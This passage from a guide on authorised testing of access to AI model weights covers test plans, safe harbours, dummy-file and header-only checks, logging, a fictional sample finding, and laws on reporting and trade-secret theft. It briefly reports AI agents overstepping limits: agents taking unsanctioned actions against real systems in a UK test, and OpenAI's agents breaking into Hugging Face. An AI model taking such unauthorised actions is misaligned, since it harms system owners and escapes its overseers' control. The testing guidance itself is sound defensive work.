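An owner who commissions a test can agree with the assessor in advance on what counts as proof and when to stop, which avoids the conflict in many bounty rules. Suppose the owner of the 2 TB model in the earlier examples wants to know what someone could do with the contractor's forgotten access key. The assessor needs written permission, a test that reveals as little as possible, and a record that the owner can check against its logs.

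### Written permission

Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, recommend a written plan for every assessment, whatever its size. They wrote the guide for NIST, the US standards agency, and although it is old, most of its advice also suits cloud storage. The plan should cover the scope, who may test, the practical arrangements, the handling of sensitive data and what to do if something goes wrong. For the contractor's key, it might contain these terms:

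- The assessor may use this key on this bucket only, from one named network address, on 18 November 2026 between 13:00 and 17:00 UTC.
- The assessor may read one dummy file in full. Any read of a real file needs separate written approval.
- The assessor may not read any weights, change or delete anything, or use any other credential they come across.
- The owner's head of security and a deputy are available by phone throughout the test.
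- If the assessor finds signs of a real intruder, testing stops until the owner allows it to resume.

Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions that leave "no room for interpretation". A rule such as "do not access sensitive data" fails that standard, because a tester could argue that a file's table of contents isn't sensitive.

The bucket's owner can authorise only what it controls. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations that use an outside provider to check whether the contract or the provider's published policy allows testing. Requesting a file in the ordinary way is normal use of a storage service, but trying to break through the provider's separation between customers is not. The bucket may also hold a customer's fine-tuned model, which the owner may have no right to show to an assessor.

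An assessor who uses an AI agent remains responsible for what it does. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, a US appeals court held in August 2026 that a user who directs an AI agent to visit a website is the one accessing the site under federal anti-hacking law. The newsletter also reports that agents in a UK government test took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. Testing the contractor's key takes a handful of requests, which the assessor can send by hand.

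### What safe-harbour promises cover

Outside researchers usually have no signed plan and rely on a safe harbour, which is an owner's public promise to treat research that follows its rules as authorised. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, offers sample wording in which the owner promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to make the authorisation known if a third party does. That statement could help the researcher's defence, but it doesn't stop a cloud provider or a customer from suing.

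The promise usually comes with strict conditions. The joint guide recommends limiting researchers to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw and lists copying data among the acts an owner may prohibit. Under CISA's template, researchers must stop as soon as they confirm the flaw or encounter anyone's trade secrets. An owner would probably regard the structure of an unreleased model as a trade secret, so an outsider who deliberately reads it could lose the protection.

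#### The US Justice Department's policy

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors has directed them, in its chapter on this law, to decline a case if the evidence shows that the person carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

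The policy was still in the manual in May 2026, and *Policy Pulse* counted it among existing protections that July. But it is guidance for prosecutors and gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. It also doesn't affect civil lawsuits under the same Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out.

Neither the policy nor a typical safe harbour addresses contract or trade-secret claims. In July 2026, a federal judge in Georgia ordered a security firm and a former Magnet Forensics contractor to take down published research on an iPhone flaw. Magnet said the work came from a proprietary technique the contractor had seen, but the firm said its research was independent. According to *Policy Pulse*, the court found that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims.

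Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, heard from dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, who mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk. Some had withheld findings for fear of the consequences. Among other precautions, the researchers suggested collecting as little data as possible.

Protection also varies between countries:

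- In Portugal, researchers have legal protection if they avoid copying data unnecessarily and delete what they obtained within 10 days of the fix, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*.
- A Latvian proposal from July 2026 would let researchers identify and verify a flaw, but its explanatory notes bar them from using the flaw to verify its impact.
- A British proposal would require researchers to stop as soon as they identify a flaw, without confirming it or assessing its severity. It would cover only about 300 accredited professionals.

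If the two proposals became law in that form, researchers relying on them could not carry out even the small reads that a proof of impact requires. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes another attempt to give outside AI researchers legal clarity, but that framework is voluntary.

Specific written permission protects an assessor better than any of these because it makes the access authorised. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors won't charge a person with access "without authorization" if someone with the power to authorise that access had done so. The assessor should therefore keep a signed copy of the plan and get any change to it in writing.

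### Testing with a dummy file

The least intrusive way to test the key is to read a file that contains nothing secret. The owner can place a dummy file of random numbers among the weights for this purpose. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, similarly says that researchers should test on user accounts they own or have explicit permission to use.

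The test has five steps:

1. The owner saves a dated copy of the bucket's access rules.
2. The program that normally saves checkpoints writes the dummy file, so that it gets the same permissions and labels as a new checkpoint. The owner keeps a SHA-256 hash of the file.
3. The assessor requests the file with a key that should not work.
4. The assessor requests it again with the contractor's key and calculates the hash of whatever arrives.
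5. The owner compares the two hashes.

Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who tighten settings for a test and loosen them afterwards, and the saved rules guard against this. The request in step 3 is a control. If that key can also read the dummy file, the dummy file may be more open than the weights, or the bucket may be open to more people than the owner thought.

If the hashes match, the contractor's key can read and decrypt a file stored the same way as a new checkpoint. The file's contents are random, so the assessor couldn't have calculated the hash without receiving the file. A one-megabyte file is enough for this test. Only a test of transfer limits needs the full-size dummy model described earlier.

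A dummy file is informative only to the extent that it resembles the real files. Suppose the owner switched to a new master key in September but the weights date from January. The dummy file is encrypted with the new key, so reading it doesn't show whether the contractor can decrypt files stored under the old one. The owner should first check the old key's rules and, if possible, make a second dummy file under that key. If the owner has disabled new encryption with the old key or can't work out how several overlapping rules interact, reading a small part of a real file may be the only way to find out.

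### Reading only the header

For a real file, the owner can approve a read of the header alone. In a safetensors file, the header is the table of contents that follows the eight-byte length field. docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's software library, describes it as a piece of text that lists every tensor in the file, meaning every grid of numbers, such as part of a layer's weights. One entry might look like this:

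```
"model.layers.0.mlp.experts.0.down_proj.weight": {
  "dtype": "BF16",
  "shape": [8192, 28672],
  "data_offsets": [0, 469762048]
}
```

The entry gives the tensor's name, the number format, the shape of the grid, and where its data begins and ends. BF16 is a format that uses two bytes per number, so the tensor should take up

8,192 × 28,672 × 2 = 469,762,048 bytes,

which matches the difference between the two offsets. The offsets count from the end of the header, not from the start of the file. If the header is 1,368 bytes long and lists 11 tensors of this size, the whole file should contain

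8 + 1,368 + 11 × 469,762,048 = 5,167,383,904 bytes.

The assessor can compare this figure with the size that the storage service reports. The format's own software similarly rejects a file if the shape, number format and offsets disagree, as its source code on docs.rs shows. If the figures match, the file almost certainly has the structure of a model, and the assessor has shown this without reading any weights. The file could still be a decoy, so the owner has to compare the header with its own records.

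#### Avoiding the weights

The assessor should first request the eight bytes that give the header's length, then request only the header. Requesting a round number of bytes, such as the first megabyte, would be simpler, but in this example it would also retrieve 998,624 bytes of weights.

The first request is also a safety check. The software rejects any header longer than 100 megabytes, so the assessor should stop if the eight bytes give a larger number. If the owner had encrypted the file before uploading it, those bytes would look random and would have only about a 1 in 184 billion chance of giving an acceptable length.

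#### When the structure is secret

The sample entry reveals the model's mixture-of-experts architecture, layer width and weight precision. The headers of all 400 files would reveal almost the whole layout. The owner therefore has to approve this read specifically, because general permission to "confirm access" may not cover it.

The assessor also doesn't have to look at the header, because a short program can check the sizes, calculate the hash and discard the text. The report then needs only the header's length, its hash and the result of the size check. If the owner considers even that too risky, the assessor should stop at the dummy file and state in the report that nobody tested the older master key.

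### What to record

Scarfone and colleagues recommend a step-by-step log of everything the assessor does, partly so that the owner can tell the assessor from a real attacker. They say the log should include at least the time, the assessor's name, the tool, the command, and the network addresses of the assessor's machine and the target. For cloud storage, the bucket, the file name and the service's request identifier are more useful than the target's address, because a bucket doesn't have one fixed machine behind it.

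| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The identity used, and the key's identifier but not its secret | Finding the requests in the owner's logs |
| The time of each request in UTC | Avoiding confusion between time zones |
| The assessor's name and network address | Telling the assessor from an intruder |
| The tool, command, file name and range of bytes | Repeating the test exactly |
| The request identifier that the service returns | Matching the request to a single log entry |
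| The number of bytes received | Showing how much data left the bucket |
| A SHA-256 hash of those bytes | Proving what arrived without printing it in the report |

The assessor should also record failed requests. A refusal is evidence about the permissions, and an owner who finds an unexplained one in the logs may spend days looking for an intruder.

#### Storing and deleting the evidence

The Department of Justice suggests two rules for sensitive data to organisations that invite outside testers. An organisation can forbid testers from saving the data or accessing it again after they first discover it, or it can let them view only as much as they need to identify the flaw and keep none of it. A tester who hashes the header and then discards it would probably satisfy the second rule.

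The remaining evidence is still sensitive because it describes a way into the bucket. Scarfone and colleagues advise encrypting it, keeping it apart from everyday systems and limiting who can open it. They warn that recovery software can restore files deleted in the ordinary way. An assessor can overwrite their own disk but usually not one rented from a cloud provider, so on a rented machine it is better to encrypt the evidence from the start and later destroy the key.

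The plan should set a deletion date and name someone at the owner's company to check that the data has been deleted. Some organisations don't let outside assessors keep any access to the data after the final report. If the test turns up signs of a real theft, the assessor should give the evidence to the owner before deleting anything, because investigators may need it.

### Checking the test against the owner's logs

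The owner should look up each request identifier in its storage log and compare the time, identity, file and number of bytes with those in the report. The assessor's claims then don't depend on screenshots, which are easy to fake.

The comparison also tests the log. If the assessor received a file and the owner can find no entry for it, the log is incomplete, and the owner can't rely on it to rule out other reads. An extra entry for the same key is more worrying, because either the assessor left something out of the report or somebody else has the key.

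The owner should then search for earlier uses of the key, as far back as the logs go. The report should state the period searched, because finding no other reads means little if the logs cover only the past week.

The report should also say whether an alert fired, and how long after the first successful read. If no alert fired, the reader needs to know two more things:

- Had the owner told its monitoring software to ignore the assessor's address? Scarfone and colleagues mention this option, which prevents false alarms but makes the absence of an alert meaningless.
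- How much did the assessor read? An alert that responds to large transfers shouldn't react to one megabyte, so a small test can't show that the owner would miss a large one.

Unannounced tests give a more realistic result because the security staff don't expect them. The contact person has to be ready to explain the alert before the staff report a break-in to the police or a regulator.

### A complete sample finding

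CISA asks reporters to describe where the flaw is, what an attacker could do with it and how to reproduce it. The finding below also includes what the owner needs to judge the strength of the evidence. Brackwater AI, its Heron model and the people named are fictional.

**Finding 1: A former contractor's access key can read the weights of the Heron model**

**Summary.** An access key that Brackwater AI issued to a contractor still worked on 18 November 2026, 232 days after the contract ended. Anyone with the key could read Heron's weight files and could probably have copied the whole model. The assessor did not read or copy any weights. Brackwater has cancelled the key.

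**Severity.** The CVSS 3.1 score is 6.5 (medium), or 8.3 (high) if Brackwater marks confidentiality as especially important. Neither score reflects that Brackwater could not recall a stolen copy.

**Authority.** Ines Moreau, Brackwater's head of security, signed the test plan on 12 November. At 14:20 UTC on 18 November, she gave written approval to read one file's header.

**Requests.** The assessor, Joseph Adeyemi, sent five requests from the address named in the plan.

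| Time (UTC) | Key | Request | Result | Bytes of the file received | Request identifier ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:04:02 | Control | Dummy file | Refused | 0 | 4C1D |
| 14:05:10 | Contractor's | Dummy file | Success | 1,000,000 | 90BE |
| 14:31:40 | Contractor's | File 1, header length | Success | 8 | 2F77 |
| 14:31:58 | Contractor's | File 1, header | Success | 1,368 | D3A0 |
| 15:30:05 | Contractor's, after cancellation | Dummy file | Refused | 0 | 61E8 |

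Requests made with the contractor's key returned the whole dummy file, and its hash matched the one Brackwater had recorded. They also returned the header of file 1, which shows that the key could decrypt a file stored under Brackwater's older master key. The header's hash matched that of Brackwater's copy, and the sizes listed in the header agree with the file's size. Brackwater found all five requests in its logs.

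**Inferred.** The key could probably read all 400 files. One rule gave it access to the whole folder, and Brackwater's inventory lists every file with the same master key and no special restrictions. Under that rule, the key could not change or delete anything.

The assessor did not test whether a limit or an automatic block would interrupt a large download, or whether copied files would run.

**Detection.** Only Ms Moreau and her deputy knew about the test, and the monitoring software was running normally. An alert fired at 14:52:10 UTC, 47 minutes after the first successful read. At 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy the model in less than half an hour.

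**Earlier use.** Brackwater's read logs cover the past 90 days and show no other use of the key. Brackwater has no read logs for the 142 days before that, so it can't rule out an earlier theft.

**Evidence.** Mr Adeyemi discarded the header at 16:10 UTC, after Brackwater confirmed its hash. He will keep the request log and the hashes in encrypted storage until 18 December and then destroy them. Ms Moreau's deputy will check that he has destroyed them.

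**Recommended action.** Brackwater cancelled the key at 15:20 UTC, and the last request in the table confirms that it no longer works. Brackwater should also set contractors' keys to expire when their contracts end, find out why the alert took 47 minutes, and keep read logs for at least a year.

The fix covers the root cause as well as the key. Scarfone and colleagues recommend looking for the root cause of each flaw, since a company that forgot one contractor's key has probably forgotten others. They also point out that a retest can confirm a fix only if it repeats the original test, so the last request uses the same key and the same dummy file.

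### Claiming too much or too little

Managers may read only the title and summary of a finding, so a careful account further down can't make up for a misleading start. An assessor who wants attention might have written this summary:

"We stole Brackwater's flagship model. Any hacker could have done the same, and nobody noticed. Rivals may already be using the weights."

An assessor who wants to avoid an argument might have written this one:

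"A storage setting is too broad. We recommend reviewing the permissions on the Heron bucket. Severity: low."

| Question | First version | Second version | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the test show? | The assessor stole the model | A setting is too broad | The key read a dummy file and one header, and could probably have read all 400 weight files |
| Who could use the flaw? | Any hacker | No answer | Anyone who has the former contractor's key |
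| Would Brackwater notice? | Nobody noticed | No answer | An alert fired after 47 minutes, which may be too late to stop a full copy |
| Has anyone already used it? | Rivals may have the weights | No answer | Brackwater found no sign of it in 90 days of logs, but has no logs for the previous 142 days |

The first version could lead Brackwater to announce a theft that didn't happen. It could also damage the assessor's credibility, because anyone who checks the logs will find that only 1,376 bytes of a real file left the bucket.

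Every statement in the second version except the severity rating is true, but it leaves out that the files are the weights of a secret model and that the key can actually read them. A busy administrator could reasonably wait until next month to fix the "broad setting", and the key would keep working until then.

One corrected summary can replace both: "A former contractor's key can read Heron's weights and could probably be used to copy the whole model. We took no weights. We found no sign that anyone else has used the key, but the logs cover only the past 90 days."

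## When the law treats access to weights as an incident, a theft or a harm

In the sample finding above, Brackwater AI found no sign that anyone else had used the contractor's key. If its logs had instead shown an outsider downloading all 400 files, Brackwater would have had to work out whether to tell a government, whether it could sue and whether prosecutors could bring charges. Some laws apply as soon as someone takes the weights, while others apply only if the theft causes harm or the thief had a particular intention.

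### Reporting a theft to a government

#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

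AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law as enacted. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The condition appears to apply to all three acts. If so, a developer whose weights end up with a competitor has nothing to report under this part of the definition unless someone is killed or injured as a result.

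Even then, the developer might not know that it had to report, because it could hear about an injury without connecting it to the stolen copy.

A theft without injuries could still qualify in one unusual situation, because the definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". That term includes a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight and contributing to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, including intangible property. If an AI agent broke into a company and stole an extremely valuable model, at least the agent's developer might have to report it. Lawyers could argue about whether an owner who still has the original files has "lost" any property.

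SB 53 also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. A large developer could therefore break the law by publicly describing its protections as intact after a theft, even though keeping quiet about the theft may be legal.

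The definition may have changed since 2025, so anyone dealing with a theft now would need to check the current wording. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The governor's office announced a stronger AI framework on 30 September 2026 and, on 18 November, further steps on mandatory safety standards.

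#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From then, frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

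The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered much more. According to the National Law Review, theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counted if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer might have had to report a theft by a terrorist group before the group used the model. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's. Unauthorised access to weights now counts only if it results in death or injury, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

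#### The European Union

The EU's rules come closest to treating exfiltration as an incident in itself. In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of model weights, even if nobody has been injured. The report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The limit is two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

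The word "serious" leaves room for judgement. A contractor who reads one kilobyte of one file has probably not caused a serious breach, while one who downloads the whole model almost certainly has.

The voluntary code applies to companies that have signed it and whose models are powerful enough to pose what the EU calls systemic risk. Companies with such models that haven't signed must still report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. But they could more easily argue that a theft without consequences doesn't count, because the Act defines a serious incident by harms such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure.

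| | California SB 53 (2025 text) | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the loss of weights is reportable | It results in death or bodily injury | It results in death or injury | It amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
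| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 5 days |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use, but voluntary |

An injury requirement reduces the number of reports regulators receive about harmless leaks. It also limits the sensitive details the state collects about companies' security, although SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law. But the authorities may learn of a theft only after someone has misused the model. An early report could help them find the stolen copy or warn other developers about the same flaw.

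### When weights count as a trade secret

An owner who wants to sue over stolen weights in the United States would probably rely on trade secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people don't know it.
- Others who could profit from it can't readily find it out by proper means.

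The weights of an unreleased commercial model should usually meet the second condition, because having them would save a competitor a great deal of money. They should also meet the third, because distillation doesn't reproduce the original weights.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California, held in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) that the owner has to prove the information was not readily available. The trial judge had told the jury that the accused company had to prove it was. The appeals court vacated the $40 million verdict and ordered a new trial, according to Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict*.

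For weights, most of the argument is likely to be about the first condition. Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect, so Brackwater probably wouldn't lose protection over one forgotten key if it otherwise restricted and logged access. An owner who had left a public link to the weights online for three years, as Microsoft did with other data, would be in a much weaker position. Openly released weights can't qualify, and Mistral might have had difficulty claiming protection for Miqu because its chief executive said the company had distributed the model openly.

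### Taking a secret without using it

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an owner sue over the acquisition, disclosure or use of a trade secret. Acquisition is enough if the person knew or had reason to know that the secret was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, electronic espionage and breaching a duty of secrecy, but not independent invention or reverse engineering.

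A contractor who downloads Heron to a drive using a key from an expired contract, then leaves the drive in a drawer, could therefore be liable without ever running the model. A court could order the contractor to hand over the drive and not to use or share the files, which may matter more to Brackwater than money.

The case is harder to prove against an employee whose job includes reading the weights. That access was authorised, so the owner has to show that the employee broke a duty of secrecy, for example by copying the files to a personal account. The owner also needs to know whom to sue, and it may not be possible to identify that person from a log of a stolen key's use.

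### Putting a figure on the loss

Suppose Heron cost $80 million to develop and a licence for such a model would normally cost 20 percent of revenue. A rival uses the stolen weights to run a service that earns $10 million in revenue, and Brackwater loses $3 million in profit from customers who switch. The three common ways of estimating damages give very different results.

| Measure | Calculation | Damages |
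|---|---|---|
| Development cost avoided | What the rival would have spent to build the model | $80 million |
| Lost profit | Profit on the customers who switched | $3 million |
| Reasonable royalty | 20 percent of $10 million | $2 million |

Brackwater may claim its own loss plus any gain to the rival not already counted in that loss, or it may claim a royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, a court can add further damages of up to twice the original award.

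Courts disagree about awarding damages for avoided development costs, which are usually the largest figure. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York threw out such an award of about $285 million because the secrets had kept their value to the owner and a court order had already stopped the rival from using them. The same argument could work for someone who stole weights, because the owner always keeps the original files. An owner might answer that the thief still had a free model to learn from, even if it has to stop selling a service based on that model.

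If nobody used or disclosed the weights, most of these figures fall to zero. Brackwater would have lost no customers, and the Act allows a royalty only for disclosure or use. It is also unclear whether a thief who never built anything with the model avoided any cost. Brackwater might recover what it spent on the investigation, but its loss would not be measured by what it spent on training.

A judge may consider a theft serious even if the estimated loss is small. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who later worked at Uber, admitted stealing one Google document and agreed that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. At sentencing, the judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced to 18 Months in Jail*.

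### What a criminal case must add

To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, US prosecutors have to prove more than unauthorised copying. They must show that the thief intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Neither the benefit nor the injury has to happen. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison.

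Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one. They don't have to prove that the thief intended an economic benefit.

Someone who copied Heron out of curiosity could therefore lose a civil case and still not be guilty of stealing a trade secret. The case is harder if the person posted the files online for free. The defence could argue that nobody stood to make money, while prosecutors could point out that every company that downloaded the model would save the cost of building one.

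Prosecutors also have to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil case. Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) suggests this deters them from taking many cases, and that they are most interested in cases involving foreign actors or massive harm. The anti-hacking law described in the previous section requires less. An outsider who deliberately accesses a bucket without authorisation and obtains information may break it even without planning to profit.

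### *United States v. Linwei Ding*

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential documents while planning a new career in China. The secrets concerned the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. They did not include model weights, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat stolen weights, but it shows how prosecutors can prove copying and intent.

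#### How prosecutors proved the copying

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that between May 2022 and May 2023 Ding pasted material from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account.

Google's monitoring missed these uploads for more than a year. A member of its security team testified that pasting had removed details such as the author and original folder, which the monitoring software used to flag files. The Wire China reports that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day.

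In December 2023, Google noticed Ding uploading 66 more files. He signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Google reopened it only after a tip that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. Google then searched its older logs and found the earlier uploads.

The logs showed material leaving Google's network, and the FBI obtained a warrant for Ding's personal accounts and found more than 1,000 of the files there. In a case about weights, prosecutors could look for the same two kinds of evidence, for example a storage log with 400 reads and a suspect's drive holding 400 files with matching hashes.

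Other evidence showed that Ding was hiding something. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at Google's office to make it look as though he was there. After Google suspended his network access, his laptop recorded him deleting thousands of the PDF files. This evidence makes an innocent explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove what he copied.

#### What the verdict covered

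Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them, according to The Wire China. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer stressed this in the closing argument and called the government's theory speculation. The jury still convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents.

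After the verdict, Ding's defence wrote that the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). That would leave 15. The owner of stolen weights may find it easier to prove a trade secret, because it can identify one checkpoint precisely instead of defending the secrecy of each document in a large collection.

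On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). Most of the uploads had ended in May 2023.

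Before sentencing, the defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors couldn't show an intended one. It cited the judge's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product (MLex, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was convicted without any proven use of the documents, but that lack of proof may help explain why his sentence was so far below the maximum.

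Ding is appealing. In October 2026, the US State Department also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### One stolen checkpoint under each law

Suppose that Brackwater trained Heron with more than 10^26 calculations and has signed the EU code. An outsider uses the contractor's key to download a complete checkpoint to a machine outside the company. Brackwater discovers the download in its logs, but nobody ever finds the copy in use.

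| Law or code | Does it apply? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025 text) | Probably not | Nobody has died or suffered an injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | Nobody has died or suffered an injury |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with a report due within 5 days | The weights have left Brackwater's control |
| Civil trade secret law | Probably, if Brackwater can identify the outsider | The outsider had reason to know the access was improper |
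| Damages for the theft | Little or nothing beyond investigation costs | There is no proven use, disclosure or lost business |
| Criminal theft of a trade secret | Only with more evidence | Prosecutors must prove an intended economic benefit and an intended or known injury to Brackwater |
| Economic espionage | Only with more evidence | Prosecutors must prove an intended or known benefit to a foreign government |

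The storage logs could be almost enough to answer the EU question. For the criminal charges, investigators would need evidence from outside Brackwater's systems, such as messages with a buyer.

Small changes to the facts would change the table. If the outsider offered the checkpoint to a competitor, prosecutors would have strong evidence of an intended economic benefit even if the competitor refused. If a criminal used the model to plan an attack that injured someone, the same download could become reportable in California months after Brackwater discovered it.

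### What to leave to the owner's lawyers

An assessor can state that someone downloaded all 400 files. Whether the download was a "theft of trade secrets" or a "critical safety incident" depends on intent, contracts and definitions that the assessor hasn't investigated. The owner's lawyers should decide these points:

- which governments, customers or insurers the owner has to notify, and by when
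- whether the weights are a trade secret and the owner's security measures were reasonable
- how much money the owner has lost
- whether to sue, or to refer the case to the police
- how long everyone has to keep the evidence

If a report carelessly calls Brackwater's security "negligent", a thief's lawyer may later quote it as evidence that the company never took reasonable measures to protect its secret. The assessor should still report the weakness, but can describe it precisely by writing that the key worked for 232 days after the contract ended. Lawyers sometimes commission an investigation themselves to try to keep its report confidential in court.

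The assessor should record when they found each fact and when they told the owner, because reporting deadlines may depend on those times. They should also phone the owner as soon as they see signs of a real theft. If they spend two weeks finishing a report first, the owner may face a dispute over whether the deadline began when the assessor found those signs.

For the download in this example, the assessor could write: "Between 01:10 and 01:37 UTC on 3 December, someone used the contractor's key to download all 400 Heron files to an address outside Brackwater's network. We told Ms Moreau at 09:15 UTC. We found no evidence that anyone has used the files, but we searched only Brackwater's own systems."
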